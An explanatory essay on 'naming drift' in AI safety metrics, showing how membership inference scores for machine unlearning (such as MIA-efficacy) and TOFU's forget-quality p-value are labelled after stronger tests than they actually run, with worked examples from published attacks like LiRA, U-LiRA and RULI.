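# Safety metrics named after stronger tests than they run

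## What the name of a test tells a reader

Researchers in AI safety often test a system by attacking it. They try to recover data that a model should have forgotten, make an image classifier err by changing a few pixels, or talk a chatbot into answering a request it should refuse. Readers usually see the result as a number in a table, labeled with the name of the attack. Few of them will read the code, so they judge from the label how strong the attack was.

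As a method spreads from one paper to the next, researchers simplify it to save computing time or to fit a new setting, but they keep its name. The result can be called naming drift, where a metric is named after a test but runs a weaker version of it. Examples appear in machine unlearning (changing a trained model so that it resembles one that was never trained on certain data), in work on the robustness of image classifiers, and in safety evaluations of language models.

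A table in a paper on unlearning might contain the entry "MIA: 0.99". MIA stands for membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. A reader who knows this would probably infer that a capable attacker looked for traces of the deleted examples and failed 99% of the time. The number may only mean that one fixed threshold on the model's confidence, the same for every example, labelled 99% of the deleted examples as non-members. A rule that labels every example a non-member would score 1.00.

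### The parts of an adversarial test

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) carefully define the membership test as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A challenger draws a training set, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the attacker either an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source, along with its correct label. The attacker may query the model and draw more data from that source, and must then say which way the coin fell.

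Most adversarial tests have the same working parts, and an evaluator can weaken any one of them without touching the name.

| Part | A strong version, for membership | A weaker version that can keep the name |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and is able to do | The attacker can query the model and collect similar data to train comparison models | The attacker sees one confidence score per example and nothing else |
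| Adaptation | The attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it | The evaluator runs a ready-made attack that predates the defence |
| Success criterion | The attacker tells members from non-members | The attack labels deleted examples "non-member" |
| Reference | A model trained from scratch without the deleted data | No comparison, or only the model before deletion |
| Combining rule | The share of members found while almost nobody is wrongly accused | The average over all examples |

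The threat model matters because it determines what the attacker can use. An attacker with access to similar data can train "shadow models", some with a given example and some without, to see how a model behaves in each case. Carlini and colleagues used this idea in an attack that found about ten times as many members of the training set as earlier attacks did at low false-positive rates. Without the similar data the attack is much weaker, but an evaluator can still call it a "membership inference attack".

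Adaptation is probably the easiest part of a test to leave out without anyone noticing. If a defence blurs the model's confidence scores, an attack that uses only those scores will fail, but that failure is little evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who has read the paper and uses other information. In privacy research, Carlini and colleagues note, more advanced attacks broke many of the defences that had no formal proof.

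The reference score deserves more attention than it gets. In the coin-flip game it is 50%, the score of an attacker who guesses. Unlearning has no such fixed reference. If a model that never saw the deleted data would score 0.90 under the same threshold, then a score of 0.99 is not near-perfect, because it shows that the unlearned model behaves differently from the model it should resemble. An attacker might be able to exploit the difference.

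### Average-case and worst-case scores

A test can combine its results into an average-case score, which describes how a system does over typical inputs or people, or a worst-case score, which describes how it does for the most exposed one. Suppose a model is trained on the records of 200 patients, and another 200 people were not in the data. A broad attack flags 110 of the patients and 90 of the others as being in the training data. A narrow attack flags 20 patients and nobody else.

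The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of non-members that it correctly labels as non-members.

| | Broad attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 55% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 0% |
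| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 55% | 100% |

The narrow attack is the greater threat to privacy, even though both attacks make 220 correct decisions out of 400. It exposes 20 people with no false accusations, while 90 of the broad attack's 200 accusations are false, so anyone accused can plausibly deny it.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives, is 0.55 for both attacks, so it does not distinguish them. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, counting ties as half. With the narrow attack, a random member has a 10% chance of being among the 20, who outrank every non-member, and the other 90% of comparisons are ties, so the AUC is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. With the broad attack, only the member is accused in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of pairs, and both people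 get the same verdict in 49.5%, so the AUC is 0.3025 + 0.495 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Carlini and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme pair of attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses on the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. They also show the problem in a real attack, the LOSS attack from earlier work, which calls an example a member if the model's loss on it (a measure of how far the prediction is from the correct answer) falls below a threshold. On a classifier trained with half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the attack reached 60% balanced accuracy. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should have been clearest, it was right only 48% of the time. It was always right among the 1% with the highest loss, so it could reliably identify some non-members but no members.

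The proposed remedy is to report the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The LOSS attack scores zero on this measure. Recent papers have largely adopted it. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses it as the primary measure and keeps AUC only for comparison with older work, and *ImpMIA* (2025) gives the example of an attack that looks competitive by AUC but fails where false accusations must be rare. The new measure is still a share of all members, so it doesn't measure the risk to the single most exposed person, but it comes much closer to the worst case than an average does.

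Even this measure can flatter an attack if members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, weight the result by the prior probability *p* that a person is a member:

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. If one person in ten is a member, only about 12% of the broad attack's accusations are right, down from 55%. The narrow attack stays at 100%, but only if its false-positive rate really is zero, and 200 non-members are too few to establish that. A true rate of 1.5% would produce no false accusations in a sample of that size about one time in twenty. At that rate, with one member in ten, fewer than half of the accusations would be right.

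Jebreel and colleagues go further and argue that membership attacks tend to overstate the danger. They count an attack as a real threat only if, among other things, the target model is not badly overfitted (tuned too closely to its training data), the attack reaches at least 95% precision, and it takes less computation than training the target did. Under these conditions they find the best-known attacks weak. Their case is strongest where an attacker hopes to learn some further fact about a person, because other people may share the details the attacker already knows. They acknowledge that membership can itself be the secret, as in a data set made up entirely of HIV patients, and there their case is weaker. Carlini and colleagues would count an attack as successful if it reliably exposed even a few such patients. The disagreement shows that a name like "membership inference attack" can make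 a reader too alarmed as well as too relaxed, depending on which parts of the test the evaluator chose.

### Older accounts of the same mistake

Worries about names are much older than these metrics. In his polemic *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers for giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He advised calling the program's main loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding.

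Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extends the complaint from programs to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and when a model outscores people on one, the press reports that computers understand language better than humans do. McDermott's advice also works quite well for the unlearning table, since a reader who saw "G0034: 0.99" would have to ask what somebody computed. But while a wishful mnemonic expresses a hope from the start, the name of a drifted metric was once accurate, and it keeps the credibility that the original test earned.

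Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two measures assess the same thing because they share a name. Wikipedia traces it to a 1904 textbook by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. The opposite error, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two names refer to different things when they refer to the same one. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, treats both as threats to psychological assessment. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, a study of eye movements, describes two widely used tests that are both called "reading comprehension". When researchers gave them to the same readers, the scores correlated at only 0.21 in one investigation and 0.15 in another. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the tests rank readers identically, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) A school that switched from one test to the other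 would be measuring largely different skills under the same name.

Machine learning has many similar cases. "AUC" can refer to the curve described above or to one that plots precision against recall, as *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) points out, and papers often don't specify which one they mean. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a team that built its system for a competition scored by "macro F1", a common summary of classification performance, without knowing that the organisers used a different formula for it. Of 42 papers describing such competitions, fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.

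Jingle fallacies get less attention than jangle fallacies, according to *Beyond redundancy*, partly because standard statistical tools are good at finding redundant measures. The reading researchers found their mismatch by giving both tests to the same people. The equivalent for a safety metric is to run the weak and strong versions on the same models. This takes more work, and nobody has much reason to do it while the two versions share a name. The jingle fallacy is also broader than naming drift, which always runs from a stronger test to a weaker one. For example, neither formula for macro F1 is a weaker version of the other.

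All these cases lack construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, from a construct, which is abstract and needs indirect evidence. The score fully supports the statement "A threshold labelled 99% of the deleted examples as non-members", which is about a criterion, but "The model has forgotten these people" is about a construct. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs, and a familiar name makes the gap easy to overlook.

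Theorists disagree about what would close the gap between a test's name and what it measures. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. For Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955), a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations, and a valid measure has to behave as the network predicts. Samuel Messick asked whether the evidence justifies the way people interpret and use a score. Denny Borsboom is stricter, requiring that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the score. Freiesleben prefers the 1955 account for abilities such as reasoning in language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess them.

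Membership is an easier case than reasoning because whether a record was in the training data is a matter of fact. A researcher can train one model with the record and one without it and see whether the score changes. A membership test can therefore meet even Borsboom's demand, though doing so requires extra training runs. The 1955 account supplies further checks that are almost as concrete. For example, a sound membership score should fall to chance on a model that was not trained on the data, and it should rise when a model memorises more. "Privacy" and "forgetting" remain constructs in the full sense, and a valid membership score is only part of the evidence for either.

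### Drift, fraud and honest weak tests

A metric's name can come to overstate what the metric computes without anyone knowingly hiding the difference. One team describes its shortcut in an appendix, the next team reuses the code and the column heading, and a third compares its own results with both. McDermott ended his polemic against his colleagues by granting that "Most AI workers are responsible people" and that they know the pitfalls of their field.

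A weak test can have an accurate name. The LOSS attack is weak, but a specialist can tell from its name what it computes, and Carlini and colleagues use it openly as a baseline. Jebreel and colleagues cite a simple threshold attack of this kind as their example of one that takes little computation, since it needs no additional models and only one query per example. If a crude attack reliably finds members, the model leaks, and a better attack is hardly needed to prove it. But when a crude attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed. Drift in a test's name therefore misleads readers most when the reported result is a pass, as it is in "MIA: 0.99".

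## Membership inference scores for unlearned image classifiers

The entry "MIA: 0.99" comes from research on unlearning in image classifiers. Forgetting has a fairly exact definition in that field, so we can identify what the score does not measure.

### Retraining as the reference

Suppose a company has trained a classifier on a data set *D*, and some people ask the company to delete their images. Those images are the forget set, *F*, and the rest of *D* is the retain set, *R*. The company could discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. The new model could not have memorized the deleted images, because it was never trained on them. This retrained model is the usual standard for judging unlearning.

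Retraining is slow, though. On CIFAR-10, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, needed about 42 minutes to retrain a small classifier, and less than three to adjust the existing one by training it a little longer on the retain set. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Most unlearning methods therefore edit the trained model and try to end up where retraining would have led:

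*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ≈ *A*(*R*)

Here *A* is the training procedure, *U* is the unlearning procedure, and ≈ means that nobody could tell models from the two sides apart. Both sides are distributions because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Comparing the weights of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model therefore reveals little. Hayes and colleagues point out that two networks can even have very different weights and compute the same function. Researchers usually compare the models' outputs instead, often with a membership inference attack.

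In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that privacy work often aims to match a model retrained without the deleted data, but they choose to drive performance on the forget set as low as possible, which makes sense for offensive or biased material. The two aims can conflict because a retrained model often does well on the deleted images, having learned from similar ones. When Jia and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the retrained model still classified about 95% of them correctly. A model that got them all wrong would achieve the lowest possible performance but fail to protect privacy, since its unusual errors would reveal which images had been deleted.

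The two aims are easy to confuse. *OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) mentions the legal right to be forgotten among the reasons for unlearning. Yet its method first raises the loss on the forget set, a step that retraining without that set does not include, and then restores performance on the retain set.

Hayes and colleagues adapt the coin-flip game for the privacy aim. The challenger unlearns a forget set before flipping the coin, and the attacker receives the unlearned model with either an image from the forget set or one that was never in the training data. The attacker also knows the unlearning procedure. If unlearning matched retraining, no attacker could guess correctly more than 50% of the time.

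### How MIA-efficacy works

Jia and colleagues use a much simpler test, which they call "MIA-efficacy". It has three steps:

1. Take equal numbers of images from the retain set and the test set, run them through the unlearned model and record its confidence on each.
2. Train one classifier to tell the two groups apart. In effect it learns that very high confidence is a sign of training data.
3. Apply this classifier to the forget set and count the images that it labels as unseen.

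The score is the share of the forget set that gets this label:

MIA-efficacy = TN / |*F*|

TN stands for "true negatives". This formula counts an attacker as correct for calling a forgotten image unseen, but in the game that answer is a mistake, because a forgotten image counts as a member. The last step includes no images that really are unseen, so the score has no false-positive rate. The attack classifier never trains on unlearned images, although an attacker who knows the unlearning procedure could produce as many as needed.

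The scores of retrained models show how weak the attack is. With random deletion on CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 13.12%. It was trained without the forget set, so the classifier should have labeled every image in that set "unseen", but it did so for only 13% of them. It mislabeled the other 87% as training data, probably because a good model is confident about most new images too. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the retrained model scored 49.80%, so the classifier was wrong for about half the images.

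An unlearned model that scores far above the retrained reference can help an attacker identify the forgotten images. Suppose the forget set has 1,000 images and the reference scores 0.60, which means that 600 of them fall on the unseen side of the threshold. An unlearned model with a score of 0.99 puts 990 there, so it treats at least 390 images differently from the reference. If it still handles fresh images as the reference does, 60% of those fall on the unseen side, compared with 99% of the forgotten ones. An attacker who guesses "forgotten" for every image on that side and "fresh" for the rest is right about 99% of the forgotten images and 40% of the fresh ones. The attack's balanced accuracy is therefore 69.5%, even though the model's score is nearly perfect.

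Jia and colleagues acknowledge that "a higher value is not necessarily better", and their tables give each method's distance from the retrained model in brackets. But in the same list of metrics they write that a higher MIA-efficacy implies less information about the forget set in the model, and a reader could easily remember only that. They tried three versions of their method, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which fine-tunes the model on the retain set while shrinking its less important weights. The versions scored 14.64%, 12.71% and 8.75%, against 13.12% for the retrained model. A reader who prefers high scores would pick the first version, although the second is closest to the retrained model.

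The score is also fragile. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) describes a plan to use it, called simply "MIA", in five variants, including correctness, confidence and entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes). Even with the ratio of retained to test images close to one to one, small changes to that ratio could move four variants to any value between 0 and 1. The correctness variant jumped to 0 or 1 once the ratio passed a certain point.

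A rough calculation with Jia and colleagues' figures suggests how this can happen. Their retrained model correctly classified 100% of the retained images and 94.4% of the test images. With 1,000 images of each kind, it would get 1,000 retained images and 944 test images right, so a classifier that uses only correctness is most accurate when it labels every correctly classified image as training data. Adding 60 test images changes the counts to 1,000 and 1,001. The most accurate rule is then to label every image as unseen, and the score rises to 1.00 although the model hasn't changed.

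### Deleting a whole class

In another common test the forget set contains every training image of one class, such as all the trucks. A retrained model then never predicts that class and scores 100%, so a higher score does bring a model closer to the reference. But the score can still be high when the model plainly remembers the class. In the results of Jia and colleagues, where SVHN is a collection of house-number digits:

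| Data set and method | Deleted images still classified correctly | MIA-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference, both data sets | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the retain set | 77% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting (adds noise to the weights) | 20% | 100% |
| SVHN, fine-tuning on the retain set | 89% | 86% |
| SVHN, gradient ascent (trains in reverse on the forget set) | 16% | 99.97% |

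After fine-tuning on SVHN, at least about three quarters of the deleted images were both correctly classified and labelled "unseen". This is probably because the model is extremely confident about the images it has just trained on again, so the threshold labels anything slightly less certain "unseen", even if the model still classifies it correctly. Jia and colleagues report both measures, so readers can notice the mismatch, which a table with only the membership score would hide.

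Using a stronger attack does not fix this test. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) omits it because an attacker could succeed without using the model. For example, anyone who knows that the company deleted the truck images can pick out the forgotten images by looking for trucks. Hayes and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting only some images of a class and comparing them with unseen images of the same class.

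### A separate rule for each image

MIA-efficacy is a population attack because it applies one decision rule to every image. This is a problem because some images are much easier to classify than others. For example, a model might give a clear photograph of a ship 99% confidence without training on it and 99.9% after training on it. For a blurry photograph of a bird, the figures might be 30% and 80%. A threshold of 95% would always label the ship as training data and never the bird, even though training raises the model's confidence in the bird by 50 percentage points.

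A per-example attack fits a separate rule to each image. The best known is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues built on shadow models. It records the confidence *p* that each shadow model gives to the correct label. The attack converts these values to a scale on which they look more like a bell curve:

*o* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

It then fits one bell curve to the outputs of the models that trained on the image and another to the outputs of those that didn't, and checks which curve better matches the output of the model under attack.

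U-LiRA, the version that Hayes and colleagues built for unlearning, changes the first group. Its shadow models train on the image and then unlearn it. If this group has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the models that never had the image have μ₀ and σ₀, the probability that the image is a forgotten one is

P(forgotten) = N(*o*; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(*o*; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(*o*; μ₀, σ₀²)]

where N(*o*; μ, σ²) is the height of the bell curve at *o*. The attacker guesses "forgotten" if the result is above one half. For the blurry bird, suppose that unlearning has barely worked, so that μ₁ = 1.4 (about 80% confidence) and μ₀ = −0.85 (30%), with both standard deviations equal to 1. If the target model gives the bird a confidence of 73%, then *o* = 1 and the formula gives about 0.84. The threshold of 95% would have called the same image unseen.

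### What the stronger attack found

Hayes and colleagues credit two earlier attempts to adapt LiRA to unlearning, but their experiment was large enough to change how researchers discuss these scores. They trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then unlearned 40 forget sets from each copy, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Every forget set held 200 images from a single class. Half of the unlearned models served as shadow models and the other half as targets. For each image, the attack had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

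For comparison, Hayes and colleagues ran a population attack by Kurmanji and colleagues. It is stronger than MIA-efficacy because it trains its classifier on the attacked model's own outputs for half of the forget set and an equal number of test images. It then tests the classifier on the other half. A real attacker wouldn't know which training images came from the forget set and which from the test set. Hayes and colleagues also tried the other population attacks in their survey, including the one by Jia and colleagues, and the Kurmanji attack did best.

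Before any unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. The population attack fell below 55% against the two best methods, ℓ1-sparse unlearning and SCRUB, which trains the model to give different outputs from the original model on the forget set. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, which puts its accuracy at up to about 65% if the population attack is at most five points above chance. A reader who saw only the population attack's result would probably conclude that little was left to find.

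This is a moderate leak on average, but it varies widely between images. For one image that the researchers examined closely, U-LiRA gave an average probability above 0.9 that it had been unlearned, across 100 models that had unlearned it. Every method also left some images more exposed after unlearning than before, so the people whose images these were would have been safer not asking for deletion.

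Unlearning could also reduce privacy for people who hadn't asked for their data to be removed. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning each made more than half of the retained images easier to identify as training data. For NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the figure was nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues think this may be expected, since many of the methods train further on the retain set and so fit it more closely. MIA-efficacy can't detect the effect because it scores only the forget set.

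They found a larger gap in PaLM 2, a language model they fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones. The planted examples were random strings, invented personal details and false answers. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher except on the random strings, where it dropped after two rounds of unlearning and returned to its original level by the tenth. By then the model assigned the strings such low probability that they stood out again, much like the images in the 0.99 example.

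One limitation of the experiment favours the attacker. The classifiers reached only 73% accuracy on test images, because they trained on half the data and without data augmentation (training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images). Jebreel and colleagues discount attacks on badly overfitted models, so they would have reason to discount these. Hayes and colleagues left augmentation out to match earlier papers on unlearning, so the comparison between the attacks is fair. But a better-trained classifier might leak less about its training data.

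### Where U-LiRA falls short

U-LiRA can also miss leaks. It assumes that models' outputs follow a bell curve, but unlearning can produce other shapes. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models' outputs formed two separate humps. U-LiRA was right only 58% of the time, while an attack that made no assumption about the shape reached nearly 80%. On one real CIFAR-10 image, U-LiRA scored 50.1%, about chance, and the other attack scored 55.6%, so an evaluator using only U-LiRA would have missed the leak.

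Naderloui and colleagues went further with an attack called RULI, which differs from U-LiRA in two main ways. The first is the choice of images to attack. U-LiRA's tests used random images from one class, most of which are hard to attack. RULI first runs LiRA on ordinary models to find the images they memorise most, then mixes these "vulnerable" images with well-protected ones in the forget set and scores only the vulnerable ones.

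RULI's second change is to the comparison group. In the algorithm given by Hayes and colleagues, U-LiRA compares models that have unlearned the image with models retrained without it. But in a real attack, the target model has been through unlearning whether or not that image was among those unlearned, so RULI uses models that unlearned other images as the comparison. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hayes and colleagues, all the shadow models appear to have been through unlearning, so the two methods may differ less in practice than their written algorithms do. RULI also drops U-LiRA's assumption of bell curves.

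Naderloui and colleagues tested the changes separately on CIFAR-10. The table gives true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would score 1%.

| Attack | Images under attack | SCRUB | ℓ1-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 1.13% | 0.5% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable, mixed with protected | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 1.7% | 1.37% |
| RULI | Vulnerable, mixed with protected | 11.8% | 1.4% |

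Against SCRUB, U-LiRA in its original setting detected almost nothing at this strict standard, and the full RULI attack detected more than ten times as much. Most of the increase came from the choice of images. The new attack added only a few points, and some of those may be because the team wrote its own version of U-LiRA from the published description. Against ℓ1-sparse unlearning, RULI did no better than U-LiRA on the same images, and neither did much better than chance.

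ℓ1-sparse unlearning did badly on another test. Naderloui and colleagues also asked whether an evaluator could tell a forgotten image's output on the unlearned model from an unseen image's output on a retrained one. The evaluator was right 81.1% of the time with ℓ1-sparse unlearning and 67.4% with SCRUB, so the method that leaked less was further from the retrained reference. It seems to have forgotten too widely, since its accuracy was 45% on vulnerable images that were not up for deletion, while the retrained model reached 96%. One score can't describe both problems, and readers can't tell from the name "MIA" which one a table reports.

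### The same pattern in privacy defences

Evaluations of defences against membership inference that involve no unlearning have much the same problem. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences on CIFAR-10. They found that, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, true-positive rates were from two to more than fifty times as high on the most vulnerable images as on a random sample.

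Even a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can miss the most exposed person entirely. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. An attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 1/|*D*|, where |*D*| is the number of people tested, or 0.002 percentage points with 50,000 people. The defence therefore passes, and it would score even better with a larger data set, although it always exposes the same person.

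Ordinary models have a milder form of the problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk to each image separately. The true-positive rate was 99.9% for the most vulnerable image and about 4% for the data set as a whole. The images most at risk tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Training 20,000 models for every evaluation is impractical, so the team planted 500 "canaries", images designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real images, and trained 64 models per defence. Mislabelled images worked as canaries against most defences. SELENA, however, trains its final model on the predictions of other models that were not trained on the image in question, and it was vulnerable mainly when a mislabelled image had a near-duplicate in the data. The attack sometimes had to change as well. Against HAMP,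 which scrambles the model's confidence values, LiRA identified only 2.1% of members in a random sample. An attack that ignored confidence and checked only whether the model correctly classified shifted and mirrored copies of the image identified almost three times as many.

### The case for the cheap score

Population attacks remain the norm in unlearning research. In 2025 Naderloui and colleagues wrote that nearly all existing work relied on them, and *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* had also started with them as the default. Some researchers now report results from both kinds of attack. Naderloui and colleagues compare a population attack with RULI throughout. One of their tests used a larger image model, with SCRUB as the unlearning method and vulnerable images as canaries. At a 1% false-positive rate, the population attack identified 1.0% of the forgotten images, the same as random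 guessing, while RULI identified 10.9%.

The main argument for the older score, MIA-efficacy, is that it takes less compute. It needs the unlearned model, one small classifier and, for the score to be meaningful, one retrained model for reference. A per-example attack needs dozens of shadow models. For 1,200 target images, with 30 unlearned shadow models for each, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much compute as training a single shadow model, and RULI about 36 times. If one run takes 42 minutes, as retraining did for Jia and colleagues, that is about eight days of computing for U-LiRA and a little over a day for RULI. A team that wants to compare dozens of settings of a new method can't spend that long on each one, and the computation would be infeasible for a large language model trained from scratch.

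Researchers also keep the older score because they need to compare new methods with earlier ones, and the published tables use it. A researcher who drops it has to run every earlier method again under the new attack. There is some evidence that the simpler test is good enough for these comparisons. Hayes and colleagues found that the population attack and U-LiRA put the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a researcher may be able to tell which of two methods is better without training shadow models.

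That result is encouraging, but it used a population attack stronger than MIA-efficacy and random images of a single class. Aerni and colleagues got a different result on the most vulnerable images. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, looked like the most private of the five on a random sample. On mislabelled canaries, the attack identified 72.2% of members, which made that defence the second-worst. Their study concerned privacy defences, so unlearning methods may behave differently, but a ranking that takes little compute is safest for choosing what to test next. It can't support a promise to the people who asked for deletion, because it doesn't show how much any method leaks.

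## Forgetting scores for language models

Retraining a modern language model without a few of its documents costs far too much for routine testing. Researchers therefore rely on substitute scores that don't verify whether the information has left the model, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes. Many of these scores come from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented people, and WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

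### TOFU and its invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. No real text mentions these people, so a model's only information about them comes from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, and an unlearning method must then remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the 1%, 5% and 10% splits). The retrained reference therefore requires only a second round of fine-tuning without those authors, rather than training a new model from scratch.

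One question asks which genre the author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer in the training data is historical fiction. A model might learn to avoid that exact sentence and still know the fact. The main score therefore uses a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style, such as one that names romance. It compares the probabilities that the model gives them:

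truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrase)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the exponent keeps long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. If the paraphrase gets 0.8 on this scale and the wrong answers average 0.4, the truth ratio is 0.5. A model that was never trained on text about Montenegro should usually have a ratio closer to 1, because its training does not particularly favor historical fiction.

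TOFU collects truth ratios from the unlearned model and the retrained one for all questions about the forgotten authors. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of one model's ratios are below 0.8 and 50% of the other's are, the gap at that point is 0.2. "Forget quality" is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one found if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues take high p-values as "indicating strong forgetting".

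This design has an important advantage over MIA-efficacy because it compares the unlearned model with the right reference, and a model loses points for overshooting that reference as well as for falling short of it.

### What a high p-value leaves open

A low p-value is good evidence that two models differ. A high one means only that the test found no clear difference, and a small test often misses differences that exist. With *n* questions per model and a largest gap of *D*, the formula in the appendix by Maini and colleagues reduces to

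*p* ≈ 2 exp(−*n* *D*²)

The table applies it to the three splits.

| Split | Questions per model | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Gap needed for a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | about 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | about 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | about 0.10 |

The same gap passes the test easily with 40 questions and fails decisively with 400. A forget quality of 0.40 on the smallest split shows neither that the models are indistinguishable nor that they have a 40% chance of being the same. To support a claim of equivalence, a researcher would have to decide how small a gap is harmless and then show that the data rule out a larger one, but calculating forget quality involves neither step. Yet Maini and colleagues describe it as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) introduces it as a measure of whether the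 unlearned model's behavior is "statistically indistinguishable" from the retrained model's.

The forty questions in the 1% split are enough to catch crude failures. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 on that split, even when unlearning ran twice as long.

The test also does not account for which question produced which ratio. Suppose the retrained model has ratios of 0.6 and 0.9 on two questions, and the unlearned model has 0.9 and 0.6. The two distributions are identical, so the p-value is 1 even though the models disagree on both questions. A per-example attack such as U-LiRA would detect the difference. Maini and colleagues considered a per-example evaluation from an image-unlearning competition but judged it infeasible for language models because it needed more than 500 copies of the model. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*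 later extended U-LiRA to text and could still detect unlearned texts "with very high confidence".

Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, and so score high on forget quality. To detect such models, they rely on a second score, model utility, which measures performance on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

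Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a case that this safeguard misses. On the 10% split, a method called inverted hinge loss came close to the best possible result on both scores. But when they asked the resulting model about the profession of a forgotten author's father, its most likely answer was the word "the" repeated over and over. Model utility doesn't cover the forgotten authors, so it can't detect gibberish that appears only in answers about them.

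A retrained model answers the same question with plausible guesses. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, these included a videographer, an accountant and a respected dermatologist in Taipei. Retrained models with different random seeds tended to favor the same guesses, while all the unlearned models gave them extremely low probabilities. Anyone who asked the unlearned model about this author could tell that somebody had tampered with it.

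Cho and colleagues propose a score called FADE that would catch this. It samples 100 answers per question from each of two models and measures the probability the other model assigns to them. Identical models would score zero, and comparing two models retrained with different seeds shows how much difference chance alone produces. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came close to that baseline, and two moved further from it as unlearning continued.

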